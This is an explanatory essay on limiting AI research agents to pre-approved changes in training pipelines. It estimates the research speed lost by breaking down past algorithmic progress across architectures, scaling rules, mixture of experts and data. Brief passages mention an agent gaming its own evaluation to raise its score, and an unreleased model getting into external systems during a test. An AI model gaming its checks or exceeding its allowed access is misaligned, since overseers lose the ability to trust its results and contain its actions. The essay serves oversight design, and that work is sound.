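# How much research speed is lost when AI research agents may make only pre-approved changes

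## Pre-approved change spaces and the measurement of algorithmic progress

An AI research agent is an AI system that proposes changes to how developers train a model, runs the experiments and decides what to keep. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch prototype is a minimal example. As *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes it, a language model edits one file of training code, runs it for five minutes on a single graphics processor, checks the new model's score on validation text, and commits or reverts the change. Other groups have built larger versions. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), no human chooses a trial once the search is running. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), an engineer first writes a plan that fixes the data, the metric and the hours available. The plan can also list changes to avoid, such as combinations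 of input features that the serving system restricts.

These agents work on the training pipeline, the whole process that turns data and computing power into a trained model. It starts with collecting text, filtering it and splitting it into the tokens that a model reads. The architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers. The optimizer is the rule that adjusts the network's weights after each batch of examples, and settings such as the learning rate control the size of the adjustments. Developers of large language models usually add reinforcement learning later, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens the behavior that worked. An agent with write access to the whole pipeline can change any of these parts.

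The case for limiting that access starts with how developers argue that a model is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument can depend on facts about training. If a safety team relies on reading the model's written reasoning, a new architecture that moves more of the reasoning inside the network weakens the team's argument, while a slightly higher learning rate probably doesn't. A team can examine each change when humans make a few a week, but it would struggle to do so when an agent finishes a trial every five minutes and makes almost 300 changes a day.

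The proposal is therefore to assess whole kinds of change once, beforehand, as medical device regulators already do for some software, and to let the agent make changes of those kinds without asking. The pre-approved change space, or the bounds, is the set of changes that need no new human decision. Bounds differ from limits on what an agent can reach, because an agent in a perfect sandbox could still rewrite the optimizer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened such limits (sandboxing, network access and permissions) across its research systems in August 2026, after an unreleased model got into external systems during a test.

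A routine change can still have a harmful result. Making a network deeper is routine, but the deeper network may be more capable, and a safety case written for a weak model may not cover a stronger one. Whoever pre-approves the changes therefore has to decide how far each setting may move.

### Three grades of bounds

How much research speed is lost depends heavily on how tight the bounds on permitted changes are. Three grades of tightness are enough to compare these bounds, though the names of the grades are not standard in the literature.

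Under settings-only bounds, the agent may change only numbers and switches that already exist. It may double the learning rate or go from 24 layers to 32, but it may not replace the optimizer Adam with a newer one such as Muon, even if the swap takes only a few lines of code, because the pipeline has no switch for it. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), a project in aerospace control, enforces such a limit through the format of the agent's replies. The language model can either stop the research or propose an experiment. A proposal consists of new values for existing settings, plus a hypothesis and a numerical failure criterion that the model must write down before the run.

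Menu bounds add a list of approved components. The agent may swap in the Muon optimizer if it is on the list, but may not use an optimizer it invented itself, however well that optimizer would have performed. Much of the older work on automated machine learning was restricted in this way. In neural architecture search, for example, a program builds networks from a fixed set of parts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) objects that such methods "operate within constrained, predefined spaces", which makes it hard for them to discover anything outside those spaces.

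Under module bounds, the agent may change only one named part of the pipeline. If that part is the optimizer, the agent may write an entirely new update rule, but it may not touch the data filter. Karpathy's prototype, which has a single editable file, is a permissive version. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) lets its agent change anything in the pipeline code but only read the environment that produces the scores.

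The evaluation stays frozen in every grade because an agent able to edit its own test can raise its score without improving the model. *SoL-Pi* (2026) uses a research agent to look for ways to make other agents cheaper to run. To prevent this kind of gaming, it fixes the metrics and tolerances before the search begins and keeps them out of the agent's control.

All three grades depend on what the pipeline already contains. If an engineer added a switch between two kinds of layer last year, choosing between them is now a settings change, though it was an architecture change before. Settings-only bounds can therefore become more permissive over time without anyone deciding to loosen them.

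When an agent proposes a change outside the pre-approved set, the proposal normally goes to a human reviewer, who may approve or refuse it. The limits do not apply to human researchers, who can still invent and test a new architecture and add it to the set for agents to use. The developer therefore loses time while proposals wait for review, and loses the good ideas that reviewers reject, but it can still benefit from other changes outside the set.

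Whether that is a lot depends on where progress comes from. *AutoResearch-RL* argues that a fixed search space does not suit frontier research, which involves wholesale changes to training dynamics, loss formulations and optimizers. But the agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents* combined and transferred known techniques, and proposed nothing as structurally novel as the original transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If most progress comes from combining and transferring known techniques, even fairly tight bounds could slow research only a little. Finding out requires a common unit for measuring the gains from a better learning rate and a new architecture.

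### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the training compute needed to match an old method's performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write this gain as a function *f*(*C*). If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute *C*, the new method reaches it with *C*/*f*(*C*). Researchers count compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. If the old method needs 8×10²⁰ FLOP to reach a given error on unseen text and the new one needs 2×10²⁰, then *f*(*C*) is 4 at *C* = 8×10²⁰.

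The qualification "at *C*" is needed because some gains are scale-dependent, meaning that they change, usually upward, as developers use more compute. Anson Ho gives an example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a modern transformer beat an LSTM, the kind of network that language modellers favoured before 2017, by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP.

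Gains from separate changes roughly multiply, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. A method's share of log gains is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. If a developer adopts three changes that bring gains by factors of 2, 2 and 25, the total gain is a factor of 100. The base-10 logarithms are about 0.3, 0.3 and 1.4, which add up to 2, so the shares are 15, 15 and 70 percent. Dividing the gains themselves by 100 would give 2, 2 and 25 percent, which leaves 71 percent of the progress unaccounted for.

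*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) makes this calculation for the transformer, estimating its gain at about 7-fold and the total gain from all algorithms over nine years at about 20,000-fold. Measured in logarithms, the transformer's share of the progress is log(7)/log(20,000), or about 20 percent, whereas dividing the gains directly would give only about 0.04 percent. At a steady rate of improvement, the 20 percent share corresponds to nearly two of the nine years.

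When Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time and multiplied the results, they predicted a combined gain of 21.7×, but adopting all of them together gave 7.9×. In logarithms, the combined gain was about two thirds of the sum of the individual gains. A share calculated from separate experiments is therefore an approximation, and adding up individual gains will overstate the total.

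### How fast algorithms have improved

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024). They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which a model's error depends on its size and its training data, with both becoming more effective by a constant percentage each year. Algorithmic progress in this sense is a residual, the improvement over time that size and data do not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to how economists infer productivity growth from whatever capital and labour leave unexplained. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The abstract of the conference version, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gives a wider 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months.

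The often-repeated total of 22,000× comes from that rate. Gundlach and colleagues, among others, date it to 2012–2023, the span of the dataset, but the original paper gives it for 2014 to 2023. The shorter span fits better, since halving every eight months for eleven years would give more than 90,000×. Ho and colleagues themselves called the number a naive extrapolation and noted that no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000×.

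Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more serious problem. The 2024 formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms, but some have better ones, and a developer that knows its methods are good may choose its training run accordingly. Suppose the better developers train on less data because they are already ahead and see no need for more. Models trained on little data then do surprisingly well, so the fit underestimates the effect of data and attributes the difference to the passage of time. This makes the estimate of algorithmic progress too high. If the better developers train on more data instead, the estimate is too low.

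Whitfill has one piece of evidence for the first possibility. The exponent that governs how quickly error falls with more data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so the estimate could be around nine times too high. Dividing the growth rate by nine would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years and reduce the 22,000× figure to about 3×.

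Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it covers only the data half of the formula. Ho and colleagues had attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in their dataset. Still, Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, concedes that the rebuttal is potentially devastating. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports the premise that developers differ. It finds that the compute they need to reach the same capability varies by up to 61×. That does not establish whether the bias is upward or downward, and in Whitfill's simulations a true rate of 45 percent a year could be measured as 16.5 percent or 93 percent.

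A total of 3× still looks too low. Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9× on very small models alone, in experiments where they set the compute themselves, so developers' choices could not distort the result. They then extended their measured trends to 2023 compute budgets and estimated 3,360× for 2012–2023, or about 2.1× a year. That is a bold extrapolation, because the LSTM runs behind it stopped about five orders of magnitude short of those budgets. If it holds, the old total is too high by a factor of 6.5, though part of that gap may be real progress that the experiments omitted, such as better data selection.

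The NanoGPT speedrun offers a second check. In this contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed error in the shortest time, with fixed data and a roughly constant model size. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds that the compute needed at this scale fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. He suspects that some of the entrants' tricks work only at this size.

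Estimates from observed models have meanwhile risen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. It estimated the effect of compute alone from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 points on average. The best models gained 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain, equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, each year. This estimate is sensitive to the 0.168 figure. The LLaMA 3.1 family alone gives 0.12, and the estimate rises to 20× a year. The calculation also assumes that gains do not depend on scale, because there was too little data to test this.

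*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives a still higher estimate. It measures how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach a capability falls after some model has first reached it, then averages the rates across capability levels using subjective weights. Catching up is probably easier than leading, since followers can train on the outputs of the leader's models.

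| Estimate | Basis | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Speedrun contest, fixed data | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical fit, pretraining only | 3× (1.5–64×, in Epoch AI's later recalculation) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Statistical fit across 38 benchmarks | 6× (1–50× across model families) |
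| Epoch AI (Anson Ho, 2026) | Personal best guess, including post-training | 10× (2–50×, 80 percent interval) |
| MIRI | Compute records at fixed capability levels | 60× |

These rows do not all measure the same thing. The upper rows exclude most improvements in data, while the lower rows include them and at least some improvements made after pretraining (the initial training on text). Policy documents tend to quote whichever range is available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2–6× a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3–60×. For current frontier models, the evidence supports little more precision than "several times a year".

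Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Nothing new is invented after the first year. Measured against an LSTM, the series still improves by about 63 percent a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Measured against an ordinary transformer, its advantage stays at 2×, so it shows no improvement.

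Limiting agents to pre-approved changes can slow algorithmic progress, but it does not restrict purchases of computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year. The slower algorithms improve relative to that growth, the less progress there is for the limits to slow.

But the total rate of algorithmic progress, however precisely measured, isn't enough to show how much speed the bounds take away. The statistical estimates come from a residual, which does not separate progress into settings, components and new designs, and Epoch AI's summary of the 2024 paper says that its model cannot reliably estimate the impact of specific innovations. Suppose a developer's algorithms would improve threefold a year without the bounds. In the worst case, reviewers refuse every out-of-bounds change and the human researchers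 invent nothing. If changes inside the bounds supply 90 percent of log gains, the developer still improves by 3^0.9, or 2.7×, and after a year its algorithms are a little over one month behind where they would have been. If those changes supply only 10 percent, it improves by 3^0.1, or 1.1×, and the lag is almost eleven months. Both lags would be the same if the unrestricted rate were tenfold, because they depend only on the share of log gains that comes from inside the bounds.

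## Refinements, new architectures and scaling rules in pretraining

Splitting past progress into kinds of change requires training models with and without each change. Gundlach and colleagues did this for 2012–2023, roughly the period behind the 22,000× estimate. The combined gain is 6,930× in an earlier version of their paper and in the abstract they presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026, but 3,360× in the latest version. Each kind of change accounts for nearly the same share of the total across versions, and the research speed lost to bounds depends mostly on those shares.

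### LSTMs and transformers

The largest item in the total is the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. Learned gates control what the network erases, stores and passes on. By the thousandth token, any information it still holds about the first has been through about a thousand updates.

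A transformer keeps the earlier tokens available instead. At each position, a mechanism called attention scores the earlier tokens for relevance and draws information mainly from the high-scoring ones. Because no position depends on a memory passed on from the one before, a chip can process a whole training text in parallel. This saves a lot of time, but FLOP counts don't measure time, so the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured reflect only how much each network learns per arithmetic operation.

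### Swapping one component at a time

Developers have also changed many smaller parts of the transformer since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues tested these changes on a model of 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. They swapped an older component back in, retuned the learning rate, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 5.3 is equivalent to guessing among about 200 equally likely tokens, but it was the lowest loss that every version could reach.

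| Newer component | What it does | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | Adjusts the weights after each batch | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | Shapes the output of units within a layer | 1.17× |
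| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | Simplifies the rescaling | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Varies the size of adjustments during the run | under 1.05× |

None of these reaches 2×. Papers that introduce a component tend to report considerably larger gains than later papers that only include it in a comparison, so adding up published claims would have given a much higher total. Some components also have benefits that this measure leaves out, such as more stable training.

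The components contribute even less when combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" that restored the old activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33 times. They think this is because the parts of each design suit one another. An old component may perform worse in a modern model than in the design it was built for, so testing it in the modern model would overrate its replacement.

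The 1.33× estimate, which comes from curves fitted to many runs, is itself uncertain, because comparing individual training runs gives 2.7×. On a log scale, 2.7× is about three and a half times as much progress as 1.33×. If the overall total stayed the same, using 2.7× would raise the share of log gains from refinements, including mixture-of-experts designs, from about 12 percent to about 21 percent.

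### Gains that grow with compute

Multiplying small gains like these gets nowhere near 22,000×, so Gundlach and colleagues looked at whether any gain grows with scale. They trained transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. For each family they fitted the best loss *L* at compute *C* with the formula

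*L* = 1.9 + *A* · *C*^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the text's own unpredictability, which no model can remove. *A* sets the height of the curve, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute rises. The fitted α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Small differences in α have large effects. To halve the removable part of its loss, the modern transformer needs 2^(1/0.093) times as much compute, or about 1,700 times. The LSTM needs 2^(1/0.067) times as much, or about 31,000 times. The transformer's lead therefore more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, which is how it could grow from about 6× to 26× within the range of the experiments.

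The modern and Retro curves run almost parallel, as do the curves for the two optimizers. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the post-2017 refinements are scale-invariant, meaning their gain stays about the same at any size. That is reasonable within the range they tested. But the slopes of 0.093 and 0.089 are not quite equal, and extrapolating the difference from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP would nearly double the refinements' gain. The LSTM comparison extrapolates equally far, so it seems a little inconsistent to accept one slope difference and treat the other as zero.

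### Dividing compute between model size and data

The second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training data, without any new component. Training compute is roughly six times the product of the parameter count and the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Later work traced Kaplan's error to the small models in the study, an incomplete count of parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

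For 10²³ FLOP of training compute, the Kaplan formula, as Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct it, gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

To convert this into a compute-equivalent gain, Gundlach and colleagues used the loss formula from the Chinchilla work, with *N* for parameters and *D* for tokens:

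*L* = 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28 + 1.69

They put Kaplan's *N* and *D* into the formula to get a loss, then calculated how much compute a developer following the Chinchilla rule would need to reach it. In the example above, that is only about a seventh as much. At around 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules perform almost identically, so small experiments would not have exposed the mistake.

This part of the study is based on a calculation, and no models were trained for it. The calculation treats the Chinchilla formula as true and is based on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's rule until it was corrected. Gundlach later wrote that older models may have been trained much less efficiently than this assumption implies. The original GPT-2, for instance, probably went over the same text many times. If such waste was common, the gain from better use of data was larger than calculated.

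### The reconstruction at 2023 compute

Gundlach and colleagues then combined the pieces at the compute typical of a notable model in 2023, roughly 10²² FLOP.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of log gains |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| All scale-invariant refinements | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The 2.6× is about the measured 1.33× multiplied by 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, an assumption the team took from other papers. Scale-dependent changes supplied 2,700× of the 6,930× in the earlier version, or 89 percent of the gain on a log scale, and they now supply 88 percent. The earlier version also extended the calculation to 2025, for a total of 21,400×, and commentaries written before the revision often use that figure. All these compute budgets follow the trend for notable models, and the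 largest training runs use far more.

A developer that already trains transformers can't gain the 352× again. The other two rows multiply to about 9.6×, or about 1.5× a year over the six years from 2017 to 2023. The Chinchilla correction accounts for nearly 60 percent of that gain on a log scale. Whether progress came from tuning or from new designs therefore depends heavily on whether the period includes 2017. One invention dominates the longer record, and a single case is very weak evidence of how often another will come along.

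The reference model matters for the same reason. Ever larger transformers improve by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, entirely because of the difference in slope. The rate is zero against a dense transformer, which uses the whole network for every token. The rate against a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule changes with scale, because the gap between the two rules first narrows and then widens.

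Most of the 63 percent would remain under bounds, because it comes from running an existing design at larger scale. Agents limited to pre-approved changes can still do that if the bounds allow the larger model. The bounds could reduce only the gains from improving on designs the developer already has. A rate measured against LSTMs, or against a historical average that includes them, would therefore overstate the loss.

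### Weak points in the reconstruction

The transformer's 352× figure depends on extrapolating the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in slope grow over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes by 25 percent in either direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they fixed the curve's coefficient instead, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, though that version also changes the losses predicted inside the measured range.

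The shares of log gains are much steadier than the total gain. If the other two gains stay at 3.7× and 2.6×, a total of 485× implies a gain of about 50× from the transformer, or 63 percent of log gains. With a total of 35,860×, the transformer's share rises to 78 percent. An estimate of lost research speed based on shares therefore depends less on the extrapolation than the total does.

A more serious concern, which Anson Ho raises in the essay for Epoch AI, is that the slopes may themselves change with scale. Earlier research on other tasks is mixed. One study of speech models found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do, while another found little difference in slope between pure transformers and hybrids that included LSTM parts. Repeating the experiment with much larger LSTMs could test this, but it would be expensive and of little commercial use.

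The LSTM may also have had worse settings than the transformer. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They did tune the learning rate separately for each architecture, try a two-layer LSTM (which did worse at every size), and remove dropout, a technique against overfitting that the standard recipe recommended. Removing dropout alone cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Such a large improvement from a single setting suggests that changing other settings may help too. Similarly, plain gradient descent looked hopeless for transformers until researchers tried much smaller batches.

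A redesigned LSTM competes with transformers. *xLSTM* (2024) changed the LSTM's gating and memory structure and reported results at least as good as those of transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that xLSTM reaches a lower training loss than a transformer for the same compute. The 352× gap is therefore between the transformer and one old kind of recurrent network, and recurrence itself may not be the problem. But xLSTM is a new architecture that came seven years after the transformer, so it doesn't support the argument that better settings alone would have made the old LSTM competitive.

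The reconstruction also falls short of the 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Better tokenizers could explain a little of this. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that an inefficient tokenizer can add 68 percent to training cost, but they leave tokenizers out of the total because the evidence is thin. Better data could explain more. Some of the gap probably comes from refinements they didn't test. For 2019 to 2023, their experiments predict a gain of 2.85×, while Gundlach infers 6.77× from the NanoGPT speedrun. He suspects that some speedrun tricks work only on small models, but he also thinks the paper likely missed some innovations. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, since the 22,000× could be too high.

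### Mixture of experts

The assumed 2× gain from mixture of experts is the easiest part of the reconstruction to challenge. In this design, the model picks a few of its alternative sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Gundlach and colleagues based the 2× figure on several papers that found gains of around 2× or less with a fixed number of experts. They set aside one estimate of 3× because the comparison was not well controlled.

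In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group found a much larger gain. They trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters and measured efficiency leverage, the compute-equivalent gain of a mixture-of-experts model over a dense one. The gain rose as the model used a smaller fraction of its experts for each token. It also rose with the training budget in every design they tested.

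From experiments at up to 3×10²⁰ FLOP, Tian and colleagues predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP. They then trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which only 0.85 billion are active for any one token, and compared it with a dense 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute. This prediction is much better supported than the LSTM extrapolation because it passed a direct test one and a half orders of magnitude beyond the original data.

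Using 7× instead of 2× for mixture of experts would raise the reconstructed total to about 12,000× and shrink the unexplained gap to less than 2×. The transformer's share of log gains would fall to about 62 percent, and mixture of experts would supply about 21 percent. But the 7× figure would be anachronistic for 2023, since Gundlach and colleagues regard the better recipes for adding experts as later than the period they studied. The result matters more for recent progress. If the gain from mixture of experts grows with scale, the rate of improvement for a series of such models, measured against dense transformers, is no longer zero.

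How quickly the gain grows with compute is unsettled. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay by J. Tillman, cites another study that estimates 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. That is nearly three times the gain that Tian and colleagues predicted, at a hundredth of the compute, so either at least one estimate must be badly wrong or the two must use very different baselines. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants without changing its exponents, so the advantage would stay roughly fixed.

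### Progress since the transformer

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the popular picture of steady exponential gains is wrong. He says he is not an expert on language models, and his essay is not independent evidence because it relies heavily on an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. He attributes progress in the core learning method to the transformer, the Chinchilla rule (which corrected a mistaken setting), and other changes that together have probably given less than a 10× gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. His 10× figure combines about 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for the refinements in the ablations, and a guess of 2× for everything the ablations left out.

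Byrnes gives two explanations for the larger numbers. First, estimates such as the 22,000× credit new algorithms with each year's growth in the transformer's lead over the LSTM. Second, company insiders may count some progress twice in estimates like that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. For example, when a company buys more chips, communication between them might reduce use of the hardware from 60 to 40 percent of its capacity. If engineers then bring it back to 60 percent, insiders may record a 1.5× algorithmic gain, even though outsiders have already counted the new chips at full value.

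As a check, Byrnes looks at Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73. GPT-2 cost around $43,000 to train in 2019, about 600× more. Byrnes suggests that this difference could be 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from software tuned to the machine and 8× from better data. He offers this split only as plausible, but it shows how training can become much cheaper while the core method improves slowly.

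Commenters on the essay raised good objections to his account. One listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that the ablations did not test, including the Muon optimizer, which the commenter put at about 2× by itself. Gundlach replied that these fall outside the paper's period, but Byrnes's estimate runs to 2026, so the omissions matter for it, and his 2× for all of them is a guess. Another commenter noted that very small experiments could easily miss gains that appear only at scale.

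Byrnes also leaves methods such as reinforcement learning out of the 10×, because he doesn't think "efficiency" describes them well. This explains much of the gap between his 30 percent a year and MIRI's estimate of 16× to 60×, which covers all stages of training and measures catching up. Anson Ho argues against relying too much on scale-dependence, because capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

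Forethought accepts that most past gains in pretraining depended on scale. Using the earlier version's figures, Tillman compares the total gain of 21,400× with the 155× gain for someone who never trained with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. With the gains spread over 2017 to 2025, the doubling time for efficiency rises from about 7 months to about 13. Gundlach dates the same 155× to 2012–2023, which would make the doubling time about 18 months. Either way, most of the 155× again comes from the transformer, and without it progress at fixed compute would be much slower still.

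Tillman's main conclusion is that attempts to hold back algorithms while compute keeps growing would mostly fail. If nobody had discovered the transformer in 2017, even a badly built one would by 2026 beat an LSTM by perhaps 100× instead of 1,000×, and somebody would notice. The same reasoning applies to a developer that sends new architectures to human review. If a design's advantage grows with scale, the developer loses more with each year of delay, but the case for approving the design also becomes more obvious.

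That holds only if someone tests the design at a large enough scale. An agent comparing transformers with LSTMs at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have reported a gain of about 6×, and the reviewer would have had no direct evidence of the 352× gain at 2023 compute. Small tests can also overstate gains. Ho cites Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. A reviewer who sees only small experiments will probably approve some useless changes and undervalue a few very important ones.

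## Gains from data and from reinforcement learning

Gundlach and colleagues compared networks by how well they predict the same text, so their experiments could not measure gains from a better corpus (the collection of training text). Patel and Han (2026), writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, varied both the corpus and the model recipe (the architecture, optimizer, starting weights and settings). They took one published recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with all 49 combinations.

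The oldest recipe is GPT-2's, and the newest is the one used for OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, starts from scrapes of the whole web and keeps the text that a classifier predicts will improve a model.

Loss can't be used to rank models trained on different corpora, so Patel and Han used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size at each. To get a compute-equivalent gain, they took a score the older version reached and found the smallest budget at which the newer version reached it.

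| What changed, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus only | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together, measured | about 15× | 1.57× |
| Both together, if the gains multiplied | about 44× | about 1.9× |

The recipe figure of 1.24× a year is close to Steven Byrnes's guess of 30 percent a year in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Patel and Han say data contributed 3.24 times as much as models, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the difference is smaller. Data accounts for about 66 percent of the separate gains and recipes for 34 percent.

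### Why the joint gain is 15× and not 44×

The shortfall looks odd given their other finding that the effects of recipe and corpus on the score are nearly additive. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each corpus explains 88 percent of the variation across the 49 combinations.

But the amount of compute needed to gain a benchmark point varies between corpora. Suppose a new recipe adds 2 points on any corpus. If ten times the compute adds 4 points on the old corpus, the recipe is equivalent to 10^(2/4), or about 3.2×, as much compute. If ten times the compute adds 6 points on the new corpus, the recipe is equivalent to only 10^(2/6), or about 2.2×. The combined compute gain from the new corpus and the recipe is therefore smaller than the product of their separate gains on the old corpus, even though their effects on the score add up exactly in this example.

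Patel and Han give no reason for the shortfall, so this explanation is a guess. It is plausible because small models trained on poor text score close to chance on multiple-choice questions, and at that level extra compute barely changes the score. The unexplained 12 percent, which mixes noise with real overlap between data and recipes, may also matter, and each of the 49 combinations had only one training run. A formula that fits well on average can also be wrong for the one pairing that the joint gain depends on, the newest data with the newest recipe.

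The shortfall makes data's share of the gain uncertain, because the share depends on which upgrade comes first. If a developer upgrades the corpus first, data supplies 12× of the 15× gain, or about 92 percent on a log scale. If the developer upgrades the recipe first, data supplies the remaining 4×, or about 52 percent.

### What the experiment leaves out

The largest runs in the experiment used more than a million times less compute than current frontier models. Patel and Han think this hides much of the value of model research, which has often aimed to keep large runs from failing. As models and clusters grow, memory runs out, or the gradients used to update the weights explode or vanish. A change that prevents this may do nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP and still be the only reason a run at 10²⁵ FLOP finishes. A compute-equivalent gain can't measure that benefit, because the old recipe never completes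 a run at the larger scale, which leaves no compute figure to compare.

They also left out tokenizers and changes that only make a finished model cheaper to run. They tuned little beyond the learning rate and expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their error bars. For data, they did not test synthetic text (written by models) or text that companies pay experts to write. Most of their corpora are selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and selecting from a fixed stock can bring only limited gains.

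The choice of benchmark matters too. The Pile, a corpus that includes medical papers, program code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the benchmark, OLMES, which tests mostly ordinary English. The order could easily reverse on a coding benchmark.

Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, had argued earlier that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is data progress. His main example is Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In his view, its architecture and training setup are practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2, yet it performs far better. He credits almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and aimed much more closely at the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge proposed testing this by training models on each combination of old and new recipes and old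 and new data at fixed compute, and he predicted that the data would matter more.

Patel and Han's result supports his claim but tests only part of it. He thinks the recent gains come largely from synthetic mathematics and code and from expert-written examples, which their corpora mostly lack. His argument also raises the question of whether the data gains extend beyond the benchmarks, since a model trained on text that resembles a benchmark will score higher on it but may not be much better at anything else.

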